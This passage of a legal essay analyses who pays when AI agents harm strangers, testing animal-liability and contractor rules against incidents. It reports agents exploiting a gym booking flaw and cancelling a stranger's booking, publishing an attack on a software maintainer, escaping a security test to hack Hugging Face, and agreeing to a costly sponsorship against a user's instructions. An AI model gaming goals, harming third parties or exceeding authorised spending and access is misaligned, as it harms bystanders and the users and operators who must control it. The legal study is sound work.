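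The English test for a dangerous species gives a similar result, because it requires a likelihood of severe damage. An agent with only a blog and a GitHub account would probably fall short, while one with access to a company's payment system might not. The test fits agents awkwardly, because an animal's teeth come with its species, whereas an agent gets its passwords and tools from its operator. Two agents running on the same model could therefore be classified differently.

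Both incidents therefore probably fall under the rule for ordinary animals, so the victim must show that the agent had an abnormal tendency and that the operator knew or had reason to know of it. But whether a tendency is abnormal depends on the baseline, and there are at least three possible baselines for an agent: the model, the agent software, and the agent as its operator has configured it.

If an agent's species is its model, the court must compare Andrew Bird's agent with other agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Perhaps most of them would also have tested the gap in the booking system when asked about moving up a waitlist. In that case the behaviour was normal and Bird owes nothing, just as Rodney MacHugh owed nothing because his ram's behaviour was normal for rams. The comparison is hardly possible for MJ Rathbun, because the operator used several models and the public does not know which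 one produced the attack.

If the species is the agent software, each agent should be compared with those on the hundreds of thousands of other computers running OpenClaw. Very few of those agents are known to have published an attack on a named stranger, so MJ Rathbun looks abnormal. The gym agent is harder to classify because the victim would need figures on how often OpenClaw agents exploit software flaws, and is not going to commission a study over a lost place in a pilates class.

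The third candidate is the configured agent, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, accounts and memory. That species would have only one member, which could not be abnormal for its kind. Widening the group to all agents with combative instructions is worse, because aggression is normal in that group. An operator who wrote "Don't stand down" would then have a better defence than one who left the default file alone.

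A more sensible approach would be to define the species broadly, as general-purpose agents built on language models, and to treat the configuration as the character of the individual animal. The instructions in SOUL.md would then be evidence of an abnormal temper. But the evidence on MJ Rathbun's temper is mixed. Shambaugh linked to a comparison of its file with OpenClaw's default, but he was struck most by how "unremarkable" the file was, and he quotes another blogger who called it "a very tame configuration". If tame instructions can lead to an attack like this one, the danger may lie in the species rather than the individual, in which case the claim fails.

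The victim's chances thus depend heavily on which kind of animal the judge compares the agent to, and animal law offers no principled way to choose. The law professor Rebecca Crootof describes a similar problem in the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without a human decision. In Just Security's *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, she writes that calling such a system a weapon or a combatant settles most of the difficult legal questions in advance, and that campaigners on both sides switch between the two labels as it suits them.

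English law makes the choice less important. Under the majority's reading in *Mirvahedy*, a trait that is normal for the species still counts if it appears only in particular circumstances. Specification gaming fits that description fairly well, because an agent may book classes normally until a limit or a full class blocks the goal, and only then exploit a flaw. The gym agent's behaviour could therefore count even if every other agent would have done the same. The victim would still have to satisfy condition (a). Since losing a place in a class is not severe damage, that would mean showing that an unrestrained agent was likely to cause damage of this kind.

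### What did the operators know?

Bird had a warning before the stranger lost their place. According to *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the agent told him within minutes that it could book classes beyond the normal limit, and he asked about the waitlist only after that. So he already knew that his agent would use a flaw to get round the gym's rules.

Whether that was enough depends on how a court describes the tendency. If the tendency is to exploit flaws to get what the user wants, it covers both acts and Bird knew of it. If it is to take things away from other people, Bird had less warning from the early bookings, although booking a place too early also keeps other members from having it. Courts have not required a dog's earlier behavior to match the injury exactly, and in *Flanders* snarling and lunging at a window could count as notice that the dog might bite. Bird had also raised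 the idea of moving to the top of a list, which requires moving other people down.

If he ordered the move, as Axios reports, the victim could argue that he is responsible for giving the command, as an owner is who sets a dog on someone. That is a more direct argument than one about the agent's character. If he only asked whether the move was possible, his knowledge of the earlier exploit matters more. In either case, he would be in a weaker position if something similar happened again. Engadget quotes him as calling the episode "a warning signal to use it responsibly", which comes close to admitting that he now knows what the agent can do.

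In the Rathbun claim, abnormality is easier to argue but knowledge is harder to prove. Nothing in the public record shows that the agent had attacked anyone before, and Shambaugh describes the case as the first of its kind. The best evidence of what the operator knew is again SOUL.md. If the operator wrote its combative lines, they can hardly deny knowing what the lines said, and Shambaugh considers the attack a predictable, if unintended, result. If the agent added the lines itself, the operator may not have known about them. SOUL.md included an instruction to tell the user about any change, but outsiders can't check whether the agent did so.

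Here the difference between American and English law could decide the case. An American court could find that someone who could open a text file at any time had reason to know what was in it. The English Act requires that the keeper actually knew, so "I never looked" might defeat the claim. The operator says they told the agent to blog so that they could read about its work instead of getting messages. New York's judges overruled *Bard* partly to avoid rewarding this kind of ignorance.

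The operator certainly knew by the time the agent reported the angry reaction. From then on the agent was like a dog that had bitten someone, and the operator left it running for several more days. If it had attacked a second maintainer in that period, that maintainer would have had a strong claim. According to Shambaugh, there was no second attack, so the rule would not have helped any actual victim.

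### Safety reports and changes of model

Model developers publish reports on how their models behaved in safety tests, and some of the results are alarming. Axios mentioned the gym story alongside a series of disclosures about agents that had resorted to hacking and deception in controlled tests. Suppose a model's report describes it exploiting software flaws to finish a task, and an operator then runs an agent on that model that does the same to a stranger.

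In an American court, the report might help the operator. If the model counts as the species, a tendency that the developer has documented across the whole model is normal. Jay Rhodes lost for a similar reason, because everyone knows that rams can be dangerous. In England, the report could help the victim, because a normal trait can count against the operator, but only if the operator had read the report or otherwise learned of its contents. A teenager who had followed an installation video could claim not to know that agents sometimes do this, but the head of AI at a technology company hardly could.

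Treating such reports as notice is also problematic because researchers often design tests to provoke misbehaviour. A finding that a model can cheat under pressure does not mean that an operator's own agent is likely to. Press coverage of real incidents may be better evidence of what ordinary people know. Krook expects knowledge of agents' dangers to spread, and someone who starts an agent now has less excuse for not knowing them than MJ Rathbun's operator had in February 2026. A safety report would probably be most useful to a legislature deciding whether to list a model as dangerous, as it might list an animal species, because what the operator had read would no longer matter once the model was listed.

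Whether an agent is still the same animal after its model changes is a question that has not arisen in animal law. If the model is the species, every change brings in a new animal, and what the operator knew about the old one becomes irrelevant. An operator could then escape a bad record by changing a setting. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models for a different reason, but would have gained the same advantage.

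It makes more sense to attach the operator's knowledge to what survives a change of model, namely the instructions, memory files and accounts. If a combative SOUL.md contributed to one attack, the next model will read the same file. Still, the new model may have dangers that the old one lacked, or it may be much safer. This has no parallel in dogs, which don't get new brains while keeping their names and training. An operator who switches to a safer model after an incident has acted responsibly, but strict liability gives no credit for it.

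### The same incidents under the German rule for pets

The German rule for pets avoids most of these difficulties because it requires neither abnormal behaviour nor knowledge of the danger. MJ Rathbun was a "social experiment" and the Melbourne agent was booking pilates classes, so both would count as pets. A court would not need to decide whether the agent's species was Claude, OpenClaw or something else. Both operators would also be keepers, since each could switch their agent off and was using it for their own purposes.

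Bird might reply that experimenting with agents is part of his occupation. But the exception for working animals covers only domestic species, so he would first have to persuade the court that agents are domestic, which is the same classification problem as before. He would then have to prove reasonable supervision. MJ Rathbun's operator, who described their own role as "min supervision", would struggle to prove that.

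An operator could still avoid the keeper's rule, because it applies only when the harm comes from the animal's own unpredictable behaviour. If MJ Rathbun's operator dictated the attack, which Shambaugh thinks possible but unlikely, the agent resembles the carriage horses that merely followed their coachman, and the operator is responsible for their own act instead. If Bird told his agent to move him up the list, he could say that it only obeyed, but by his account he had not told it to cancel a stranger's booking, so that method came from the agent.

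Section 833 does not cover a damaged reputation or a lost booking, so neither victim could rely on it, but a legislature could still borrow its structure. A country that copied the German rule for pets, or the French rule for all animals, would avoid the problems of species and knowledge, which come from the common-law rule for domestic animals.

A drawback of strict liability is that some careful operators would have to pay damages. The usual justifications for it apply fairly well to them at present. Shambaugh exposed the operator to no comparable risk, the operator chose to run the agent, and any benefit or amusement went to the operator alone. The argument from unequal risk will weaken if agents become as common as dogs.

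### Was the MJ Rathbun agent ownerless?

Weinstock's example of a fox is an agent that, according to the interview, was "no longer controllable and didn't have an owner". The interview does not name the agent, but its description of rejected code and false rumours matches MJ Rathbun. By the operator's own account, this classification is wrong, because somebody had set the agent up, chosen its models, told it what to work on and answered its messages. The Decoder quotes the operator's parting words to it, "we had good intentions, but things just didn't work out". After Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, its GitHub account became inactive.

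Shambaugh's earlier posts more accurately described the agent as "of unknown ownership". A dog that bites someone does not become a wild animal because it has no tag and its owner is hiding. The operator would be the agent's keeper under both English and German law.

In the framework's defence, a victim who cannot identify an animal's owner is no better off than one attacked by an animal without an owner. Domesticity is also partly a matter of control, and an operator who sends messages of five to ten words exercises little. But because the framework puts control and the owner's identifiability on a single scale, an operator who hid well enough would turn a pet into a wild animal, and nobody looks for a wild animal's owner. It would be better to ask separately whether someone is responsible for an agent and whether the victim can find them.

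The later account has the same problem. Farrar illustrates the wolf with OpenAI agents that gained access to the internet in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a security test, and then hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face. The agents surprised their creators, but everyone knows who the creators were. Weinstock has stronger candidates for ownerless systems. One is a chain of thousands of agents instructing one another, in which nobody can connect the harm to any person's decision. Another is the "set it and forget it" agent that keeps running after its task is over, which Weinstock compares to a stray dog. Under the English Act, though, a stray's last keeper is still its keeper.

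### Where the comparison breaks down

The philosophers Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the animal comparison altogether, as Danaher reports on Philosophical Disquisitions. They argue that people create robots entirely, writing the software and knowing the circuits completely, whereas an animal's owner can only train what nature has supplied. They agree that manufacturers should not escape liability, but because robots are manufactured products with some degree of unpredictability. They think comparing robots to animals adds nothing to that argument.

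Danaher replies that domestic animals are also partly artificial, since people have bred them selectively for generations, and that nobody fully understands a complex robot, because large teams build it from existing parts and some of its software is opaque even to experts. This reply is especially strong for language models, whose behaviour comes from training on text rather than from rules a programmer wrote. MJ Rathbun's operator did not create any of the models, and was much like someone who buys a dog from a breeder and then trains it. Johnson and Verdicchio's objection is therefore a stronger argument against applying animal law to developers than to operators.

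Control is harder to compare. Danaher recalls the neuroscientist José Delgado, who implanted electrodes in a bull's brain and stopped it in mid-charge with a radio transmitter. The law doesn't require dog owners to do anything like this, probably because it would be cruel. An operator can set a spending limit, require approval before each post or stop the program. Unless agents have moral status, which nobody has yet established, these controls don't wrong the agent, so the law could reasonably expect more control from an operator than from a dog owner.

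Crootof (2018) accepts that animals are in many ways the best comparison for autonomous weapons. She notes that both can act independently and unpredictably, and that neither can have the guilty mind that a war crime requires. She still thinks the comparison misleads, because picturing a single creature with a body makes it harder to see how programs differ from animals. An animal keeps some independence even when someone coerces or tricks it, while an outsider can rewrite a program or take it over completely. Programs can also download what other systems have learned, and malicious software can copy itself.

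The biggest problem with applying the known-tendency rule to AI agents is that they can be copied. One dog's bite reveals little about another dog, so it is reasonable to judge each owner by what they know about their own. But if a thousand people run the same model with the same instructions, one agent's misbehaviour is a warning about all of them. A rule that treated each operator as having no warning until their own agent misbehaved would ignore most of the available evidence.

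The old rules also depend on settled knowledge about animals. A judge can find without an expert that dogs seldom kill people or that frightened horses bolt, because people have lived with both for thousands of years. Operators may replace a model within months, before anyone has learned how it behaves. But this unfamiliarity does not necessarily favour operators. The law is strictest about exotic animals partly because the public knows little about them. By that reasoning, an unfamiliar model should start under the rule for wild animals and move to the milder one once people understand it.

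One of Crootof's reasons for abandoning the comparison does not apply to private operators. There is no international law on animals that fight in wars, so comparing weapons to them supplies no rules, but victims of ordinary accidents can draw on a large body of animal law. She would also make states strictly liable for what their autonomous weapons do, which is similar to what the people she criticises propose. She prefers to write new rules openly instead of stretching old ones, and the trouble over species and changes of model supports that preference.

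The most obvious difference between agents and animals is that people give agents instructions in words. Defenders of the comparison can answer that people instruct trained dogs too, and that the results can be just as surprising. Crootof describes how the Soviet army in the Second World War trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. The trainers had practised with their own diesel tanks, so on the battlefield the dogs ran towards Soviet tanks, which smelled familiar. The dogs had learned what the training rewarded rather than what the trainers wanted, and the gym agent's shortcut was a similar failure.

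The answer works for single commands but not for a task such as finding bugs in scientific software, submitting the fixes and writing about the work. No one can give a dog such a job and let it choose the methods. The longer and more open-ended the instructions, the more a court will need to know what the operator authorised and what the agent added. Courts have not had to decide whether a dog exceeded its authority, so animal law offers little help with that question.

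## When must a person who hires a contractor pay for the contractor's wrongs?

Vicarious liability makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs. An independent contractor is someone who agrees to produce a result and chooses how to do the work, and a person who hires one normally owes nothing for the contractor's wrongs. This rule has several exceptions, and most lawsuits against hirers are about whether one of them applies.

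### Why employers pay and hirers usually do not

Hale (2020), writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court in *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants*, reviewed the usual reasons for making a blameless employer pay. The employer probably has more money than the employee, or has insurance. The employee was working on the employer's behalf and as part of its business. The employer created the risk by assigning the work, and had at least some control over the employee.

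These reasons do not carry equal weight. In a 2016 case, Lord Reed said that the ability to pay is not in itself a principled reason for liability. He also thought control mattered less than it once did, because modern employers can often tell their staff what to do but not how to do it. He relied mainly on the idea that whoever uses other people to carry on an activity for their own benefit should bear its risks. The activity need not be commercial. In that case the prison service had to compensate a prison catering manager injured by a prisoner's carelessness, although the prisoner had no employment contract.

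The same idea protects people who hire contractors, because a contractor runs a separate business. *Puckrein v. ATI Transport, Inc* (Long, 2006), a New Jersey decision, quotes a standard American textbook's explanation that the hirer has no right to control how the contractor works, so the contractor is the proper person to prevent accidents and spread their cost. A roofing firm, for instance, knows more about working safely at height than the householder who hires it, and can include the price of insurance in its bills.

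The rule dates at least to *Quarman v Burnett* (1840). Two women who owned a carriage hired horses and a driver from a stable. The driver left the horses unattended, they bolted, and someone was hurt. The women did not have to pay, because the driver worked for the stable.

### How courts tell an employee from a contractor

In the United States, the usual test is control. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, another of the American Law Institute's summaries, an employee is someone whose employer controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of their work. A restaurant can tell its cook how to cut onions, but it can tell a plumber only which sink to mend, not which wrench to use. When the answer is unclear, courts look at who supplies the tools, whether the pay is by the hour or by the job, how long the arrangement lasts and whether the worker has a distinct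 trade. Under the same section, an employer can be liable even if the work was unpaid.

English courts ask more directly whose business the worker was carrying on. According to a judge whom Hale quotes, contractors run their own businesses and keep the profit or bear the loss, while employees work for a wage in someone else's business.

*Barclays* shows how the two approaches can lead to different answers. Between 1968 and about 1984, the bank sent job applicants, many of them teenagers, to Gordon Bates, a doctor in Newcastle, for a medical examination. He saw them alone in a consulting room at his home, and 126 people later alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The bank made the appointments and supplied the form he filled in. According to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the Court of Appeal thought this gave the bank enough control because it could direct what he did,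 even if not how he did it.

The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the bank was not vicariously liable for anything Bates had done because he was in business for himself. He received a fee for each report, could refuse any examination, probably carried his own insurance and had many other patients and clients. A bank also tells its window cleaners and auditors what it wants from them, and that does not make them its employees. Redmond and Cross (2020), in *Vicarious Liability for the Torts of an Independent Contractor*, describe the single question in the case as whether the contractor rule had survived two 2016 decisions that widened vicarious liability, and the court held that it had.

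### Detours, frolics and deliberate wrongs

An employer pays only for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of employment. Under section 7.07, that scope covers assigned work and other conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes.

The classic statement of the rule comes from *Joel v Morison* (1834), in which a cart knocked down a pedestrian in London and its owner said the cart had no reason to be in that street. Baron Parke told the jury that a master is liable when his driver goes out of his way while on the master's business, but not when the driver is "on a frolic of his own". The jury found for the pedestrian. If a bakery's driver turns off her route to buy a sandwich and hits a cyclist, the bakery must pay because she has only made a detour. If she hits the cyclist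 after abandoning her deliveries to take the van to the seaside for the day, she is on a frolic and she alone must pay. In cases between these, courts consider how far the driver went, for how long and why.

An employer can be liable for a worker who breaks its rules while doing its work. In 1862 an English court held a London bus company liable for a driver who had pulled across the path of a rival's bus, although the company's written instructions forbade it, because he was still driving the company's bus and trying to win passengers for it. Otherwise, any employer could avoid liability by forbidding carelessness.

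It is harder to decide when an employer must pay for deliberate wrongs, because employees seldom commit them to help their employer. Canada's Supreme Court decided two cases on child abuse in 1999 and reached opposite results. A children's home had to pay for abuse by an employee in the home because the job had significantly increased the risk. A children's club did not have to pay for abuse by an employee at his own house outside working hours, although he had met the children through his job.

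English courts reached different results in two cases against the supermarket chain Morrisons. In 2016 the company had to pay for a petrol-station attendant who had abused a customer at the counter, followed him to his car and beaten him. In 2020 it did not have to pay for an employee who had leaked its payroll data. The judges in the later case stressed that the leaker was pursuing a vendetta against the company itself. An employee who is trying to damage the employer is hardly doing its work, even if the job provided the opportunity.

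### Careless selection, instruction and supervision

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts sets out the contractor rules in sections 55 to 65. Section 57 states the basic rule that the hirer is not vicariously liable for the contractor's wrongs, and the sections after it list the exceptions. Sections 55 and 56 cover the hirer's liability for their own carelessness, which the victim must prove.

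The hirer's most common mistake is choosing the wrong contractor. Under Long, the victim must show that the contractor was incompetent for the job, that the incompetence caused the harm, and that the hirer knew or should have known of the incompetence. An earlier New Jersey case resembles the rule on dogs with a known dangerous tendency. A door-to-door salesman working as an independent contractor assaulted someone, and the court let the claim against the company proceed because the company should have known of his record of violence.

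Whether the person who hired a contractor must pay depends a lot on how broadly the court describes the job. In *Mavrikidis v. Petullo* (Garibaldi, 1998), Karl Pascarello, who owned a service station in New Jersey, had hired Angelo Petullo's firm to lay new asphalt. Petullo's son drove through a red light in an overloaded truck with one brake missing, hit Alice Mavrikidis's car and spilled hot asphalt over it, leaving her with burns on 21% of her body. Pascarello had called the firm's trucks "junks", but he had also seen that Petullo's earlier paving jobs were good. By four votes to three, the state's Supreme Court held that Pascarello had hired a competent paver and did not have to inspect the paver's trucks or check the drivers' licences.

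*Puckrein* came before the same court eight years later. A lorry hauling for a waste company ran a red light because its brakes were bad, and killed a married couple. This time the contractor's whole job was haulage, and the court held that a haulier without valid registration and insurance is not competent to haul. The insurance certificate the waste company had on file had expired two months before the crash, and the company had not checked the registration or insurance of the lorries it used. The court therefore let the claim against the company go ahead.

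In 2026 the US Supreme Court considered a similar claim against a broker, a firm that finds truckers for shippers. A truck had hit Shawn Montgomery's vehicle and injured him. According to Advocate Magazine's *After Montgomery*, he alleged that the broker, C.H. Robinson, had hired the trucking company even though federal inspectors had found it deficient in driver qualifications, working hours, maintenance and crash rate. The lower courts dismissed this claim because a federal statute bars states from enforcing laws related to brokers' prices, routes or services.

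However, the statute makes an exception for state safety rules about motor vehicles. The Court held unanimously on 14 May that a claim for careless selection of a trucker falls within this exception, according to the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d* (2026). Montgomery could therefore continue with his claim, but he still had to prove it. Claims Journal's *Montgomery v. Caribe Increases Litigation Activity, Not Shipper Exposure* (2026) stresses that the Court created no new duty. Hanson Bridgett's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026) adds that two justices called the case "close" and pointed out that a broker can defend itself by showing that it vetted the trucker reasonably.

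A hirer can also be careless in instructing or supervising a contractor. If a householder assures a digger driver, without checking the plans, that no gas pipe runs under the lawn, and the driver hits one, the householder is answerable for the explosion. Ordinary hirers do not have to supervise a competent contractor constantly, but they cannot ignore a danger they have noticed.

### The fireworks at Todmorden Cricket Club

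The best-known English case on careless selection involved amateurs on both sides. In November 1997 Todmorden Cricket Club, in Yorkshire, engaged a two-man stunt team called Chaos Encounter to put on a display with explosives at a fund-raising event. Litigation Letter reports that the men, Mark Hindle and David Read, were unpaid and that there was no written safety plan. They asked Bottomley, who had no training with explosives, to help.

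The case note *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club* describes the method. The team had set metal tubes into the ground and filled them with petrol. Bottomley was to lower a plastic bag of gunpowder into each tube, and someone else would then set it off from a distance with a car battery. One tube exploded while he was lowering the bag, and he was badly burned.

He sued the team and the club. Estates Gazette's *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club and others* summarises the trial judge's findings that the display was potentially very dangerous, that Bottomley's safety equipment was inadequate, and that the team was amateurish, whatever impression it had given the club. The club appealed, arguing that it had chosen the team with reasonable care and that, in any case, a contractor's helper should seek compensation from the contractor.

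In 2003 the Court of Appeal rejected both arguments. It agreed that a helper can usually claim only from the contractor, because most occupiers of land can show that they took care to choose someone competent. But it held that the club owed Bottomley a duty of its own, because the club wanted something dangerous done on its land for its own benefit. The club broke that duty by not making the checks that such a display called for. The club was a voluntary body and the team worked for free, but neither fact excused the club.

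The reports disagree about the insurance. Litigation Letter says the club itself had none. According to the Law Gazette, the club's duty was to make sure the team had public liability insurance, which pays people whom the insured injures. The case note treats insurance as one sign of competence, which is easier to defend. Being uninsured does not cause an explosion, but a professional display team would normally have a policy, and a hirer who asks for it may discover that the team is not professional.

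English courts have since avoided turning this into a general duty to check. In *Naylor (T/A Mainstreet) v Payling* (2004), a nightclub hired a security contractor whose doormen held local authority licences. The Court of Appeal held that the club did not have to enquire further unless the circumstances were exceptional. A hirer who relies on a sensible licensing scheme has normally done enough, but there was no such scheme for Chaos Encounter.

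### Retained control

Under section 56 of the Restatement, a hirer who keeps control over part of a contractor's work must use that control with reasonable care. The jury in *Mavrikidis* found that Pascarello had kept control of the paving, and the judge ordered his business to pay 89% of the damages. He had paid for some of the asphalt and told the pavers to start in front of his repair bays so he could keep working. The higher courts ruled that this did not amount to keeping control, because a customer may specify the result and the order of the work without taking over the method.

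In *Becker v. Interstate Properties*, another New Jersey dispute, the developer had kept more control. Its contract with a paving company required the developer's written approval for every subcontractor. The federal appeals court held that this power made the developer answerable if the paving company chose a subcontractor carelessly.

Under these rules, a hirer who checks nothing may be liable for careless selection, while one who gives detailed orders may be liable for retained control, or may even turn the contractor into an employee. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) describes freight brokers as facing both risks after the Montgomery decision. In principle, a hirer can avoid both by checking thoroughly before hiring and then leaving the method to the contractor, but that is hard to do if something goes wrong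 halfway through the job.

### Dangerous work and non-delegable duties

In the cases so far, the hirer has to pay only if the hirer was careless. For some kinds of work, the hirer must pay for the contractor's carelessness even after choosing the contractor well and not interfering with the work. Lawyers call the hirer's duty in these cases *non-delegable*, meaning that the hirer remains responsible for the work being done carefully even when someone else does it.

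Especially dangerous work is the main example. The Restatement covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, in section 58, and work that poses a "peculiar risk" in section 59. In a 1959 case that New Jersey courts still follow, a city's parking authority hired a contractor to demolish a building, and part of it collapsed onto the property next door. The authority had to pay because demolition is dangerous in itself. According to Garibaldi, transporting hot asphalt is not dangerous in itself, because Mavrikidis was hurt by bad driving and bad brakes, which are ordinary road risks and not peculiar to paving.

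England has a similar rule, which comes from a 1934 case. A contractor taking photographs in a cinema set the curtains on fire with burning magnesium powder, then the usual way of making a flash, and the hirer had to pay. The rule is much criticised, partly because most jobs are dangerous if done badly enough. In 2008 the Court of Appeal limited it to work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take.

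Other non-delegable duties arise from the hirer's relationship with the victim. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson provided by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that if the contractor's staff had been careless, the education authority would be liable.

Lord Sumption identified five features of such cases. The victim is especially vulnerable or dependent, like a child, a patient or a prisoner. An existing relationship puts the victim in the defendant's care, and the law can infer from it a duty to protect them. The victim has no control over whether the defendant does the job itself or passes it on. The defendant has passed on an essential part of its own duty. Finally, the contractor was careless in carrying out that part. A passer-by hit by the swimming teacher's car could not use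 this rule, because the school has not taken that person into its care.

### Must a hirer choose someone who can pay?

The hardest dispute about careless selection concerns contractors who are competent but have no money. In August 1972 a truck ran over Gary Becker, a 19-year-old building worker, on the site of a $1.5 million shopping centre in New Jersey. The truck belonged to a subcontractor with $10,000 of insurance and a net worth of "a couple of thousand dollars". Becker's medical bills had already reached $35,000. He argued that the developer should not have allowed anyone who could not pay for an accident onto the site.

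Writing for a divided federal appeals court, Adams (1978) accepted the argument in *Gary R. Becker, Appellant, v. Interstate Properties*. The subcontractor could not pay, so either Becker or the developer had to bear the loss. The developer could pass the cost on to the centre's users, was well placed to insist on proper insurance, and benefited from the low prices that an underinsured subcontractor can charge. There was also evidence that policies of up to $250,000 were standard in the industry. If a jury agreed that the developer had been unreasonable, the developer would owe the difference between the insurance it had required and the amount it should have required.

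Judge Hunter dissented, arguing that no other American court had recognised such a duty and that it would make it harder for new contractors with little capital to find work. He also objected that the majority had tied the duty to the hirer's wealth. The majority had said that the rule need not apply to people of modest means, or to a private individual who hires someone to repair a house. It had to address this because Alaska's highest court had rejected the same idea, reasoning that most of the hirers affected would be ordinary wage earners.

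The federal judges were only predicting what New Jersey's own courts would decide, and they were wrong. In *Mavrikidis* the state's Supreme Court held that a lack of money is not a kind of incompetence, for much the same reason as Hunter's. *Puckrein* later made an exception for insurance that the law requires for the job itself, as it does for driving a lorry on a public road. So the argument in *Becker* survives mainly where a legislature already requires people who do a certain kind of work to be insured.

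### The German rule for workers

Section 831 of the German Civil Code is more lenient toward employers than the common law. Under it, anyone who uses another person to perform a task must pay for harm that person unlawfully causes to others in performing it. But the employer owes nothing under this section if it proves that it took reasonable care in choosing the worker and, where the task called for it, in supervising the work and providing equipment. It also owes nothing if the harm would have happened even with such care. The rule covers workers who take instructions, so independent contractors usually fall outside it.

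If a German bakery's driver knocks down a cyclist, the bakery can avoid liability under section 831 by proving that it chose and supervised the driver well. An English bakery has no such defence. The German rule has the same structure as the rule for working animals. Section 831 requires that the worker acted unlawfully, but the worker need not have been personally at fault.

### The contractor as a defendant

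The common law's basic rule about contractors assumes that the victim can sue the contractor. If a roofer drops a slate on someone's head, it is fair that the householder isn't liable, because the roofer owes the injured person a duty of care, earns money from the work and can buy insurance. New Law Journal quotes a comment on *Barclays* that contractors should typically have their own insurance.

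Sometimes a contractor has no means of paying a claim. Bates died in 2009, and his family had received his estate of more than half a million pounds before the litigation began in 2015. His insurers no longer covered the claims. The people who said he had assaulted them could not sue him, and the Supreme Court still refused to make the bank pay in his place. In *Puckrein*, all the defendants whom the jury found liable were also unable to pay. The courts accept that this can happen to any claimant, since any contractor may die or go bankrupt. But the doctor and the haulier were legal persons, who could owe duties, own property and be sued.

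## Is an agent more like an employee, a contractor or neither?

An operator who tells an agent to fix bugs or book a class, and leaves the method to the software, resembles someone hiring a contractor. If the law treats the agent as a contractor, the operator normally owes nothing when it harms a stranger, but if the law treats it as an employee, the operator must pay for the wrongs it commits in the course of its work, however careful the operator was. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that neither comparison fits easily, because tort law expects harm to come either from a tool that somebody controls or from a person who can be held responsible for it, and an agent is neither.

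### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to fit agents into the existing rules on contractors and employees. Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what it takes for two people to act together. Each must intend that they act jointly, their plans must fit together, each must adjust to the other and stay committed, and both must know all this. Yao doesn't think software meets these conditions, but it can imitate them well enough for people to rely on it as a partner. Harm often follows when it turns out that the user and agent never shared a plan. A court should therefore look for the point at which the agent departed from what the user had authorised.

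Yao sorts interactions by who does the planning. In pure tool use, a human controls every step, as with a calculator. In collaboration, the human and the software divide the planning. Usually the human sets a goal and the agent works out the steps, but sometimes the software advises and the human acts, as when lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues a goal that no human gave it. Yao's example, drawn from lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that gradually starts encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm.

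| Interaction | Legal comparison | Who should pay, according to Yao |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | Defective product | The maker, if the tool or its warnings were defective |
| Human sets the goal, agent chooses the means | Independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
| Software advises, human acts | Professional relying on a consultant | Either or both, depending on how clearly the software showed its uncertainty |
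| Autonomous drift | Employee on a frolic | The developer, under strict liability for a defective design |

A single incident can pass through several of these types, so Yao classifies the harmful step and not the incident as a whole. The main evidence is the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's messages, the agent's outputs and commands, and any approvals. A court should put four questions to it:

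1. Does the log contain an overall goal set by a human?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Did the step fall within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step without asking for confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or reaches outside the user's ordinary environment.

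The answer to the second question largely determines the category. If there is a chain, the agent chose an unauthorised means to an authorised end, and Yao applies the contractor rule. If there is no chain, or the agent pursued a new end of its own, Yao treats the agent as an employee on a frolic. If a step was high-risk, the agent should have asked first, but the risk alone does not change the category.

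Under the contractor comparison, a user who asks an agent to get them a speaking slot at a conference chooses only the result, while the agent chooses whom to contact and what to offer. Yao would therefore hold the developer, or the deployer who put the system into service, liable for giving the agent such broad abilities without limits. Yao likens the liable party to a firm that equips a contractor with dangerous tools.

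Yao argues that a user is not liable for an agent's "computational frolic", just as an employer is not liable for an employee's frolic (a departure from the job for the employee's own purposes). In Yao's view, the developer must pay instead, because it designed a system that could abandon the user's goal without checking.

Neither comparison makes the user vicariously liable, though users may still be liable for their own carelessness. The choice of comparison therefore matters more to the developer. Under the contractor comparison, the parties will argue about whether the developer set sensible limits. Under the frolic comparison, the developer is strictly liable once a court accepts that the ability to drift is a design defect.

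### The Davos sponsorship

The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes how Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco startup, asked an agent one evening in January 2026 to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, then went to bed. The agent found people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated at length with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning, against Heyneman's instructions, it had committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend.

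On Yao's analysis, the log would probably show a goal that Heyneman had set, and sponsorship is an expensive but recognisable way to reach it, so the contractor comparison applies. A request for a speaking slot or some meetings does not authorise a five-figure payment, and nobody confirmed this one. Yao would assign responsibility first to whoever let the agent negotiate and agree to terms without a spending cap or an approval step. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts or payments.

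The startup Shortwave could bear this liability, because the agent ran on its product Tasklet. Its founder, Andrew Lee, told the New York Times that a bot may draft any number of emails, but that users should prevent it from sending any without checking with them. Lee also told CBS News that the company does not recommend using agents for shopping. These comments suggest that the company understood the risk, but it is unclear from the news reports whether Tasklet offered Heyneman an approval step. If it did and he knowingly switched that step off, Yao would let a court increase his share of the liability.

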